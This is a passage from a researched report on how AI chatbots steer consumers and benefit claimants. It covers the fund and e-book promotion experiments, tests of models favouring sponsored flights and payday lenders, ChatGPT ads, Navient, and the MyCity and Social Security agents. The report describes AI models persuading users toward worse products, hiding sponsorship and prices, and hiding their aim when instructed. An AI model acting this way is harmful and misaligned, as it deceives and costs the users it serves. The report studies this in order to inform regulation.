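The professionals were about as good as the lay advisers at promoting the better fund but noticeably better at promoting the worse one, where only 38.4% of investors resisted them. Their overall influence was 10 points below that of the two chatbots combined, but with roughly 100 investors for each promoted fund, that gap could be due to chance. Prolific also relied on these advisers' own descriptions of their jobs. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot outdoes an untrained person with a small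 bonus, but only weak evidence that it outdoes a professional.

The comparison between groups is less reliable than the comparison between the two directions of promotion. A random draw determined the direction, but the researchers ran the groups on different days, and the groups contained different mixes of investors. For example, 38% of the investors without advice came from Africa, compared with 16% of those with lay advisers. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results.

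Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for the source of the chatbots' advantage. Conversation length did not explain it, since most investors sent one or two messages to either kind of adviser. The chatbots used the fees as an argument a little more often (in 91% of chats, against 81% for humans) and wrote in a more analytical style, but neither difference accounted for the gap. They then had GPT-5 mini rate each adviser's persuasiveness from 1 to 9 without showing it whether the adviser was a chatbot or a human. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Among advisers with equal scores, the gap in success shrank from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2.

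This suggests that the chatbots argued better, but it doesn't show why. The model that rated the chats had also written the advice in 60% of them, and it may have rated its own style more highly. However, a model from another company, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. When the researchers also took writing style into account, a gap of 6.3 points remained. Some of that gap may come from the label, if investors assume that software is more objective or better at sums.

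Another possible explanation is that some human advisers may have given up the £2.50 to recommend the fund they thought was better, while the chatbot was instructed never to deviate from its assigned fund. The researchers coded whether an adviser recommended a fund, not whether it was the assigned one, but the transcripts could be used to test this explanation. The lay advisers fell furthest behind when they were assigned the worse fund, as we would expect if some of them were honest. If so, the chatbots' advantage came partly from obedience rather than persuasiveness, and a bank that replaced its staff with a chatbot would lose the occasional employee who refuses to push a bad product.

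People also readily followed AI financial advice in other studies. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people, who followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional. Yet when they could choose an adviser freely, most picked the professional. Greubel and colleagues cite a field experiment with a large European savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), in which involving a human banker could make customers more willing to follow AI-generated advice.

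### From an invented fund to a real bank

The investors had very little at stake. At average returns, choosing the worse fund cost about 4p for someone investing 45 units per period and about 6p for someone investing 100. Few people would check a calculation carefully to save that little. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and, when they had it, gave more correct answers. But even with money at stake, access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 39% to 7%.

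At 45 units, the worse fund left investors with 3.3% less, which is not a trivial loss. On a £50,000 pension pot, it would be about £1,700. A customer with that much to lose might compare the fees herself or ask someone else, but she might also never learn that there was anything to compare.

Because the funds were invented, investors couldn't look up their reputation, ask a friend about them or learn from an earlier purchase. This probably made the chatbot more influential than it would be with a well-known fund. Every investor in the advice groups also had to send at least one message, whereas many bank customers never open the chat. However, Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that real investors often buy costlier index funds when nearly identical cheaper ones are available, so familiarity doesn't reliably protect them.

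The instruction to promote a fund is the hardest feature to carry over to other cases. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first talked to ChatGPT, which had no instruction to favour any amount. They rated it more convincing than other participants rated human advisers, but average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. When the researchers asked the model the question directly, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 trials. In conversation it adapted to the user, and when it suggested an amount, the average was only £36.70. A convincing chatbot therefore does not necessarily push all its users towards the same choice.

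AI advice can still change individual choices when it has no product to promote. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people such advice on 30 kinds of decision, and on average it moved them away from their initial inclinations. These shifts may cancel out across a population if the advice does not consistently favor one option. But a bank's assistant can come to favor one option without being instructed to promote it, as the boiler assistant may have done. The Bayreuth experiment indicates how strongly customers might respond to such a bias, but it did not measure how many banks' chatbots have one.

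### Proposals for regulators

Greubel and colleagues conclude that regulators should rely less on disclosure and examine a chatbot's built-in objectives and its recommendations. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, forbids firms from giving staff incentives to recommend one product when another would better meet the client's needs. The researchers want regulators to clarify that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI system to favour a product.

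Their most concrete proposal is a "dominance screen". If two available products offer equivalent benefits and one never pays more than the other after fees, the firm should not recommend the inferior one unless it documents something about the client that reverses the ranking. This would have caught the boiler loan, since the 9% loan had the same term, fees and conditions. The firm would have to run the check for each customer rather than once for each product, because fund A is the worse choice at 100 units and the better one at 45. The check would also have to include products the chatbot doesn't mention, or it would miss an omitted loan.

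The screen is deliberately narrow. Few real products differ only in their fees, and a bank could avoid the rule by attaching a minor benefit to the more expensive one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's position on brokers is similar and has the same difficulty. It holds that recommending a costlier product is not in a customer's best interest if everything else is equal, but that other benefits may justify it.

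The researchers also suggest that firms keep records of recommendations and the alternatives considered, and that unusually low customer satisfaction trigger an audit. But satisfaction looks like a weak signal, since investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A bank with an honest version of the chatbot for comparison might notice that difference across thousands of chats. If the chatbot had favoured the worse product from the start, the bank would see only a steady rating of 3.75, which is fairly respectable.

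## Sponsored products in chat assistants

The Bayreuth chatbot promoted one of only two funds, and users could check its advice by doing the sums. A shopping assistant picks a few products from thousands, and its operator may earn more when customers buy certain ones. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports an experiment on how often shoppers chose products that a chatbot promoted for a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested, without shoppers, how readily language models favour a sponsor when another product would suit the user better.

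### Listing a book first and arguing for it

The shoppers were 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the titles each person saw to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

About 400 people used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. Everyone else talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time in a swipeable row, with the sponsored book first. In one version, the chatbot used the catalogue's neutral descriptions. In the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to take the sponsored book. One of these three versions labelled the book as sponsored, another left it unlabelled, and in the last the researchers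 also told the chatbot to hide its aim.

| How people met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, listed first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, listed first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat, promoted | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, promoted with a warning and a label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat, promoted subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

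People choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book 20% of the time. The rate was not significantly higher with search placement, and it was only 26.8% when the book was listed first in the chat. When the chatbot promoted the book, the rate rose to 61.2%. The layout and order stayed the same, so the increase came from what the chatbot wrote, and checking only the ranking would have missed most of the influence.

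A product's position would probably matter more in a longer list. Swiping past one book to see four others takes a second or two, but few borrowers would read through forty loans.

The results also give a rough estimate of decision influence. If someone chooses from a single list of five, the promoted book has a 61.2% chance of being chosen, and the other four share the remaining 38.8%, or 9.7% each. Promotion raises a book's chance by 51.5 percentage points, while first place alone raises it by 8.5. This calculation ignores that people could ask for more than one list. The neutral chatbot in Bayreuth had an influence of 52.8 points, but in a very different kind of choice.

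### What the chatbot wrote about the other books

Three language models checked the chatbot's description of each book for eleven persuasion techniques, and a technique counted only when all three agreed. The chatbot praised almost all sponsored books beyond what the catalogue supported, but rarely did this for other books. It rarely gave praise that was demonstrably false. It also linked sponsored books to the user's tastes more often than other books, by 65 percentage points.

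The chatbot also played down unsponsored books. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common for these books, and descriptions that gave no reason to read the book were 42 points more common. On average, the chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

These two ways of playing down the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the chatbot chose its techniques in response to each user, and users who were easy to persuade may have prompted different replies. Praise was also too common for the data to show how much it mattered. Still, a flat description is close to an omission, because the reader sees the book on the screen but learns nothing that would make her want it. A ban on false statements would not stop a bank's assistant from describing its 9% loan in this way.

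When the chatbot had to hide its aim, it described the alternatives more fully, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8. The share of people choosing a sponsored book also fell by a third, though promotion still worked considerably better than listing the book first.

### How many people noticed

After choosing, participants were asked whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. A person's detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, so someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who said no scored zero.

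The score therefore depends on both noticing bias and identifying the sponsored books. In the unlabelled promotion group, 22.3% reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives a score of about 17.9% when multiplied. Most people scored low because they noticed no bias, not because they named the wrong book. In the search group, 11.7% reported bias but were right only 24.4% of the time, not much better than guessing. This suggests that about one person in ten reports bias regardless of what they are shown.

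Even among people who had read a warning and seen "Sponsored" labels, only 39.9% reported bias. Some of the others may have seen the label but not considered an openly sponsored product biased, so the 35.1% score probably understates how many people noticed the sponsorship.

The label's effect on choices is also uncertain. The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. The labelled and subtle versions also ran two weeks after the others, so differences between the two groups of participants could have affected the comparison.

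### What people did once they knew

Participants could keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three promotion groups, by 3.2 points where the chat did no more than list sponsored books first, and by 1.2 points with search, which was not a significant change. In the unlabelled promotion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book took the dollar the second time, while 5 who had taken the dollar chose to keep their book.

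The researchers conclude that the chatbot had really convinced people, since most kept their book when they could have swapped it for a dollar. But participants couldn't swap it for another book, so the result doesn't show how many would have chosen differently without the promotion. A sponsored book was also as likely as any other to be a good one, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the people the chatbot influenced were worse off.

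### Seven conflicts between a sponsor and a user

In the e-book experiment, the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Wu and colleagues studied how models behave when an operator merely asks them to favour its sponsors and doing so would hurt the user. They based seven situations on US advertising rules and on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers are truthful, relevant and clear, and say as much as needed. They tested 23 models in the first situation and fewer in some of the others.

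| Situation | Reply that favours the sponsor | How often models gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, the sponsored one dearer | Recommend the dearer one | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, GPT-5.1 50%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
| User asks to buy an unsponsored product | Bring up the sponsored one | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 88% |
| Reply describes both products | Make the sponsored one sound better | Grok 4.1 Fast 96%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0% to 4% |
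| Sponsorship might put the user off | Leave out the sponsorship | Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, GPT-5.1 89% |
| Sponsored product has a drawback, here its price | Leave out the drawback | Qwen 3 Next 24%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0% |
| Model can do the task itself | Recommend a sponsored service too | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
| Sponsored service is likely to harm the user | Recommend it | GPT-5.1 71%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0% to 1% |

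The first five situations concern a flight from New York to Mumbai. The unsponsored flight cost $500 to $699 and the sponsored one $1,200 to $1,500. (Wu and colleagues call the sponsored flight almost twice as expensive, but these ranges imply that it usually cost more than twice as much.) Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. No model did well throughout. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, which favoured the sponsor least in several situations, almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

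The operator's instructions explain part of this. In one version, the operator asked the assistant to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights, and in another to guide customers towards buying them. A model that recommended a sponsored flight was doing roughly what the operator wanted. Wu and colleagues treat the wording as a suggestion that a model can decline, so the rates measure how often each model goes along with a commercial request that would cost the customer at least $500.

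When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's best interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A bank that gives its assistant a similar instruction would need to test how it affects recommendations.

### Richer customers, poorer customers and commissions

On average, models recommended the expensive flight 64.1% of the time to customers who seemed well off, such as a neurosurgeon or a law firm's senior attorney, and 48.6% of the time to customers such as a fast food worker or a single parent. The gap tended to widen when models reasoned before answering. An assistant could therefore recommend a different product to a customer because she mentioned her occupation in passing.

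In a further test, the researchers gave the models the customer's wealth and the operator's commission, set at 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price. They described each model's behaviour with an equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − dearer price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission

Here α is the model's basic inclination to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the cost for the customer, and γ is the weight it gives to the operator's earnings in dollars. The price difference is negative, so a model with a positive β recommends the expensive flight less often to poorer people. Most models had a positive β, but the effect of the commission was less consistent. This may be partly because some models already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. A small commission offers little protection if the instruction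 to favour a sponsor is enough to produce the recommendation.

On average, models still recommended the more expensive flight 21.4% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheaper one, and 31.5% of the time when she could afford neither.

### Scoring what a reply leaves out

Wu and colleagues measured omissions when a customer asks to book a particular unsponsored flight. They counted the replies that mentioned the sponsored alternative and calculated two rates among only those replies. Price concealment is the share that left out the price information needed for a fair comparison, and sponsorship concealment is the share that did not disclose the sponsorship. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the replies.

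Both rates count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. To estimate how often customers would encounter the omission, one has to multiply by how often the model mentioned the flight. With reasoning and a poorer customer, Qwen 3 Next mentioned it in 55% of replies and left out the price in 29% of those, or about 16 in every 100 requests. Without reasoning and with a richer customer, it mentioned the flight in 97% of replies and left out the price in 49% of those, or about 48 in every 100 requests.

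Averaged across models, the rate of concealment was 21% for price and 65% for sponsorship. These rates measure only how often the information was missing, not whether the models meant to hide it. Most of the stronger models nearly always gave the price. The judge found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers, so a check for factual errors would have passed every reply. The instructions did not ask the models to disclose sponsorship, and a real website might add its own sponsorship label.

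Neither rate measures how often a model fails to mention the better product, the omission that harmed the borrower with the boiler. In this test the customer had already named the cheaper flight. The first situation comes closer, because one version of the prompt told the model to suggest a flight and add nothing else, so a model that chose the sponsored flight left the customer unaware of the cheaper one. But because that prompt kept the model from mentioning both flights, the result doesn't show how often it would omit the cheaper one if given the choice.

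### Payday loans for people short of money

The last situation is the only one about borrowing. Wu and colleagues named two payday lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, as sponsors. Payday lenders make short-term, high-cost loans, often to people with poor credit or an emergency expense. Wu and colleagues instructed the assistant to promote the two sponsors "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit".

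The user then described a problem and asked what to do. In one version, her rent was due in a few days and she was a few hundred dollars short. In others, she needed a laptop for school, a car repair, or insulin for her younger brother, or she had gambled away her savings.

Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next did so every time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested them, so the instruction did not force models to do so.

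This is stronger evidence against the models than the flight results. In the flight test, the models were told to treat sponsors favourably, but here they were told to do so only when it benefited the user, so they were free not to mention the sponsors. Someone a few hundred dollars short of rent might do better to ask her landlord for more time or a credit union for a small loan.

The rates are a poorer measure of how strongly the models promoted a product. A reply that mentioned a payday lender last, with a warning about its charges, would presumably count the same as one that recommended it first. Wu and colleagues also do not report how often the replies included cheaper options, which would largely determine whether a desperate reader took the loan.

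### Spending by shoppers, and earlier experiments

In an article for ProMarket, a website on competition policy, Amit Zac and Michal Gal describe a laboratory experiment in which they measured how much 265 people spent on an item of clothing on Amazon. Each person had €15 and could keep the change. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had instructed to steer them towards more expensive items.

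People with the steering version spent over €1 more on average than those who used search. People with an AI assistant also spent more in general, even though ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini had no instruction to steer them. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the assistants' preference for established brands, whereas Amazon's search favours bestsellers. If they are right, an assistant can raise spending even when its recommendations aren't sponsored.

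The more expensive clothes did not have higher Amazon ratings, though ratings are a crude measure of quality. People who used the assistants trusted them less than search users trusted search, and found the task harder, but still spent more.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which people chose between two products in a hypothetical purchase after talking to an assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers varied which product the assistant favoured and instructed it not to lie. About 36% of participants would have switched if it had favoured the other product, a decision influence of 36 points.

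In that experiment, 61% of participants noticed the steering, far more than in the e-book experiment. A preference for one product is easier to spot when there are only two. The steering had a weaker but still significant effect on participants who noticed it.

*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes a study in which 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot. One version included product suggestions in its replies, such as a particular calorie-tracking app for someone who wanted a diet plan. Half of the people whose chatbot labelled its suggestions as sponsored said they had not noticed any advertising. Many participants preferred the replies with advertising, although the ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks.

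### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. BestMediaInfo reported at launch that adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, would see them. OpenAI promised to label the ads as sponsored, separate them visually from the answer and keep them from influencing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October, gives totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

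ChatGPT's advertising system chooses ads based on the conversation and runs separately from the system that writes the answer. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the advertising system turns the chat into search queries to find possible matches, and a language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that the system holds auctions for the placements.

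Since August, OpenAI has also accepted some ads for financial and health products, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). The company had changed its rules four times since March. Someone who asks ChatGPT about borrowing for a boiler might therefore see a lender's ad next to the answer.

If OpenAI separates ads from answers as it describes, the closest comparison in the e-book experiment is the chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, which had a small effect. The comparison is loose because a labelled ad beside an answer differs from first place in a list. It also assumes that advertisers do not influence the answers, and the public evidence for that comes mainly from OpenAI. GPT-5.1's rates in the flight tests are not evidence against OpenAI's description, because Wu and colleagues gave the model their own instructions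 and did not test ChatGPT's advertising.

OpenAI also reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. Such measures could miss a chatbot steering users toward sponsored products within its answers. The e-book shoppers rated their experience 4.16 out of 5 both when the chatbot promoted sponsored books and when it only listed them first.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a newer format, Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by the business. A test of the format was announced in September. Sponsored Agents are closer to the chatbot that argued for its sponsor, although a user who has just clicked an ad has more reason to expect a sales pitch.

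Outside researchers have started to study how the ads reach people. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports counts of ads in ChatGPT and in Google's AI answers across five shopping categories. Such counts measure exposure, but they don't show whether advertising changes the answers themselves. Testing that would require comparing answers to the same questions with and without a paying advertiser, and it seems no independent researcher has done this yet.

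### From e-books and flights to loans and insurance

A bank cannot assume that its assistant would move 61% of borrowers to a promoted loan. Most of the e-book shoppers preferred a dollar to their book, so they had less reason to compare carefully than someone borrowing $6,000. The similar result in Bayreuth adds less support for that figure than it seems to, because the investors there had only pennies at stake. Real sponsors could also promote books or loans that match what the user has just asked for, rather than random ones, which might make the promotion more effective.

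Financial products are also harder to judge than books. A reader can look at a book's description and will know within a few chapters whether she likes it. A borrower pays for a poor loan over several years, and a policyholder may discover a gap in her cover only when she makes a claim. Both may have to rely more on the assistant's description than a book buyer does.

Lenders and insurers usually provide formal documents before a customer signs, which gives her another chance to notice a high price. But those documents describe only the product she has chosen. The borrower with the boiler would see in them that her loan costs 14%, but not that the bank offers another at 9%.

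The low rates of price concealment are especially hard to apply to loans. A flight has one price, which a reply either gives or omits, but a loan has a monthly payment, an interest rate, fees and a total cost. The assistant that quoted "about $205 a month" would probably pass the flight test because it gave a price, even if it left out the $1,380 in interest.

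## Benefit offices and loan helplines that route people or leave options out

A helpline or benefits office can send people to the wrong place or leave out the option that would suit them best, even when it has no sponsor to favour. Sometimes it does this because it is quicker. The best-documented example involves human advisers rather than software. US authorities accused Navient, a company that collected student loan payments and advised borrowers by telephone, of moving struggling borrowers into costly payment pauses without telling them about better plans.

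### Payment pauses at Navient

A borrower who can't afford her monthly loan payment has at least two options. Forbearance lets her stop paying for a while, but interest keeps building, and the servicer, the company that manages the loan, later adds it to the debt. An income-driven plan bases her payment on her income. Forbearance might suit someone who starts a new job next month, but it is usually a poor choice for someone whose income will stay low. *Education Department found indications of deceptive practices by Navient* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) cites a government estimate that three years of forbearance would add $6,742 in interest to a typical $30,000 loan.

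In January 2017, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued Navient, then the country's largest student loan servicer, with more than 12 million borrowers. The CFPB alleged that Navient had steered borrowers who might have qualified for income-driven repayment plans into forbearance, which was cheaper and simpler for the company. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Navient Corporation*, the alleged incentive was that Navient paid staff more for resolving calls quickly, and enrolling someone in an income-driven plan took longer.

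Navient denied steering borrowers into forbearance. Its chief executive said staff raised it only after ruling out the other options. The company also pointed out that the government paid it less for borrowers in forbearance, according to HeraldNet's *Gov’t questions unfair student loan practices*. The lower fee doesn't rule out a financial motive, because a company can save more in staff time than it loses in fees.

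The Education Department had some direct evidence from a review dated May 2017, in which its staff listened to 2,388 calls between Navient and borrowers, each shorter than five minutes. WJCT's *Student Loan Servicer Steered Some Borrowers To Higher-Cost Plans, Government Says* reported that the Navient employee offered only forbearance in nearly 10% of them. The Los Angeles Times reported that the department picked the calls at random from a batch of 219,000, and the same share of that batch would be about 20,000 calls. The rate may have been lower in longer calls, which leave more time to explain a plan, and some borrowers may have heard about the alternatives on another day.

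The reviewers wrote that borrowers were "not given the opportunity to decide" whether another option would have been better, a finding Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted in a letter to Navient. A department spokesperson said that nothing in the review showed that Navient had applied forbearances inappropriately. Both statements could be right, because a borrower may have been entitled to the forbearance she received and still have had no chance to compare it with other options.

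### What Navient said it owed its callers

In a court brief, Navient argued that the CFPB did not accuse it of a single misstatement on this point, only of failing to tell borrowers about income-driven plans. It also told the Education Department that it knew of no requirement to go through every option "on each and every call", according to NPR (2018). In its request to dismiss the lawsuit, Navient argued that it was not a borrower's adviser and that there was "no expectation that the servicer will act in the interest of the consumer" (GlobalCapital, *Navient should drop the customer-friendly claims*). The magazine noted that Navient's website was promising a more customer-friendly approach at the time.

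In August 2017, a judge refused to dismiss the case but did not decide who was right. Navient later questioned 14 of the 15 borrowers the CFPB had identified and said that all 14 had been told about income-driven plans. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm blog, some of this information came before the borrowers obtained forbearance and some immediately afterwards. This weakens the claim that Navient hid the plans altogether, but a borrower who first hears about a cheaper plan after accepting forbearance has made that choice without knowing about the alternative.

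The cases ended in settlements, so no trial established whether Navient had steered borrowers. In 2022 Navient reached a $1.85 billion agreement with 39 state attorneys general, which also covered allegations of predatory private lending. NPR's *Navient reaches $120 million settlement for misleading student loan borrowers* (2024) reports that the company cancelled $1.7 billion of debt and paid $95 million to reimburse 350,000 borrowers roughly $260 each. Each reimbursement was about 4% of the extra interest in the government's three-year example, though many borrowers will have paused payments for less time.

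In September 2024, a court entered an order that Navient and the CFPB had agreed to. It required Navient to pay $100 million in compensation and a $20 million penalty, and banned it from servicing the federal government's main student loans. The CFPB called the steering illegal in its announcement, but no court reached that conclusion. The Education Department made the narrower and better-supported finding that staff mentioned only one option on some calls.

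### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. Officials promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to the local newsroom The City (2024). When reporters from The City and another newsroom, The Markup, tested the chatbot in 2024, it gave answers that would have led businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and a tenant turned away for this reason would never see the chatbot's advice to the landlord.

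The city corrected some answers and added a warning not to use the chatbot's responses as legal or professional advice. In March 2025, while the chatbot was still officially in testing, the city expanded it to cover city services in general, including benefits.

That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) also described how the chatbot often failed to answer questions it should have been able to answer. When asked about cash assistance, for example, it replied that it had no information because its knowledge was "limited to New York City government topics". Someone who needed the money could reasonably conclude that the city did not offer any. In one weekly report, city staff analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had left 23 about government services unanswered, including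 five about childcare.

Small differences in wording could also determine whether a parent got help. When the auditors asked about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old", the chatbot gave no useful reply, but gave a detailed one when they wrote "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that this could particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. They may also be the least likely to guess that rephrasing the question would help.

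The city and the auditors disagreed about how often the chatbot failed. The city put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%. The auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025 by counting every question asked, rather than only those the system had recorded as prompts. They also reported that 71% of user ratings were negative, while the city put the figure at about 2.25%. Both figures seem to describe the same complaints. In July and August, 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer were dissatisfied, which is 71% of the ratings but about 2.3% of the roughly 2,200 questions.

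Neither percentage is a good estimate of the error rate. Unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating, which would make 71% too high, but the city's figure treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. Ratings also miss errors that users believe. A landlord who wanted to refuse vouchers might have given the wrong answer a thumbs up.

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save the city money. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

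### The US Social Security telephone agent

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits to about 74 million Americans. Its national telephone line uses an AI agent meant to give callers information about benefits without an employee's help. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), the agent answers 74 frequently asked questions. All the line's automated services together, including those for requests such as replacement Medicare cards, handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the year to September 2025, up from about 300,000 a month the year before.

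A list of 74 answers can cover many routine calls, but not unusual ones. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a call by John McGing, a former SSA employee, who wanted to know how to keep his son from receiving overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The agent kept giving him generic answers to other questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached an employee only after the agent seemed to malfunction. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's former chief information officer, said her team had worked on such an agent under the previous administration but wanted to clean up the policy data before releasing the agent.

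One caller's experience isn't enough to tell how common this is, and the SSA's published statistics are little help because they mostly measure how long people wait. The inspector general found the figures accurate. The average wait fell to 7 minutes in September 2025, partly because the SSA counts anyone who accepts a callback as waiting zero minutes. Callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about an hour.

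The SSA also surveys callers, but only those who have spoken to an employee. Of those who responded, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers served only by the agent can leave feedback on the SSA's website, and staff review transcripts of automated calls, but there is no comparable figure for whether these callers got what they needed. A call from someone who received a replacement card and a call from someone who hung up on an irrelevant answer might both count as handled by automation.

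The agency has kept the system. In October 2026 it reported an average wait of 5.6 minutes for the fiscal year and said that call routing and voice recognition handled 40% of calls (*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). Waits were shorter partly because more employees were answering calls. In July 2025, the SSA began assigning about 1,000 local office staff a day to the national line, and the average wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July.

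### When customers cannot reach a person

Employees can notice when a caller has asked the wrong question, or correct what an automated agent told her, but only if the caller reaches them. The Social Security Administration (SSA) lost nearly 1,800 of the specialists who help people apply for benefits and nearly 1,300 contact representatives in the first year of the Trump administration, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP, 2026), a left-leaning research group. The disability rights organisation DREDF has asked the agency to provide alternatives to its AI telephone systems.

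Banks had the same problem earlier. The CFPB's 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* found that the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and cited an estimate that 37% of the population had used one in 2022. The report describes "doom loops", in which a chatbot keeps repeating unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a human. One person was told to pay a debt she said she did not owe, by a company where she had no account, and the chat kept telling her to log in. Another had a credit card payment due that day and expected a late fee because the assistant kept sending her in circles.

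Some of the chatbots recognised a dispute only if the customer used particular words. If she used others, the bank might never open a case, leaving no dispute in its records to investigate. The report relies on complaints, so it can't be used to estimate how often any of this happened. Many banks were using simple systems with preset replies, and today's language models handle unusual phrasing much better. But even with a better model, customers may be unable to reach a person, because the operator decides whether to offer that option.

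### America.gov and changes to what an agent will answer

The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for federal information, on 29 September 2026. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) quotes its promise of "simple answers only from official government sources". At launch, the chatbot was not connected to agencies' own services. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order requiring agencies to help connect them later.

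The chatbot at first contradicted the president's false claim to have won the 2020 election, but within two days it had stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The change shows how quickly a central service can start leaving out a subject for all its users at once, though it isn't evidence about how the chatbot answers questions on benefits. A similar change in a benefits office would require instructions to hundreds of employees.

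### A claim that nobody refuses

Suppose a mother in New York wants help paying for childcare. Her son is over the usual age limit, but he has special needs, and state rules allow exceptions for such children. She asks a city chatbot whether she qualifies. It compares her son's age with the usual limit and replies that she probably does not, without mentioning the exception, so she never applies.

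Since she has not applied, no official looks at her son's circumstances, and the city never sends her a decision. She therefore has no stated reason to question and nothing to appeal. If a friend tells her about the exception a year later, she can still apply, but she may not recover the help she missed. If nearly everyone who gets this reply gives up, the chatbot is making a de facto decision, even though the city could truthfully say that it never refused her.

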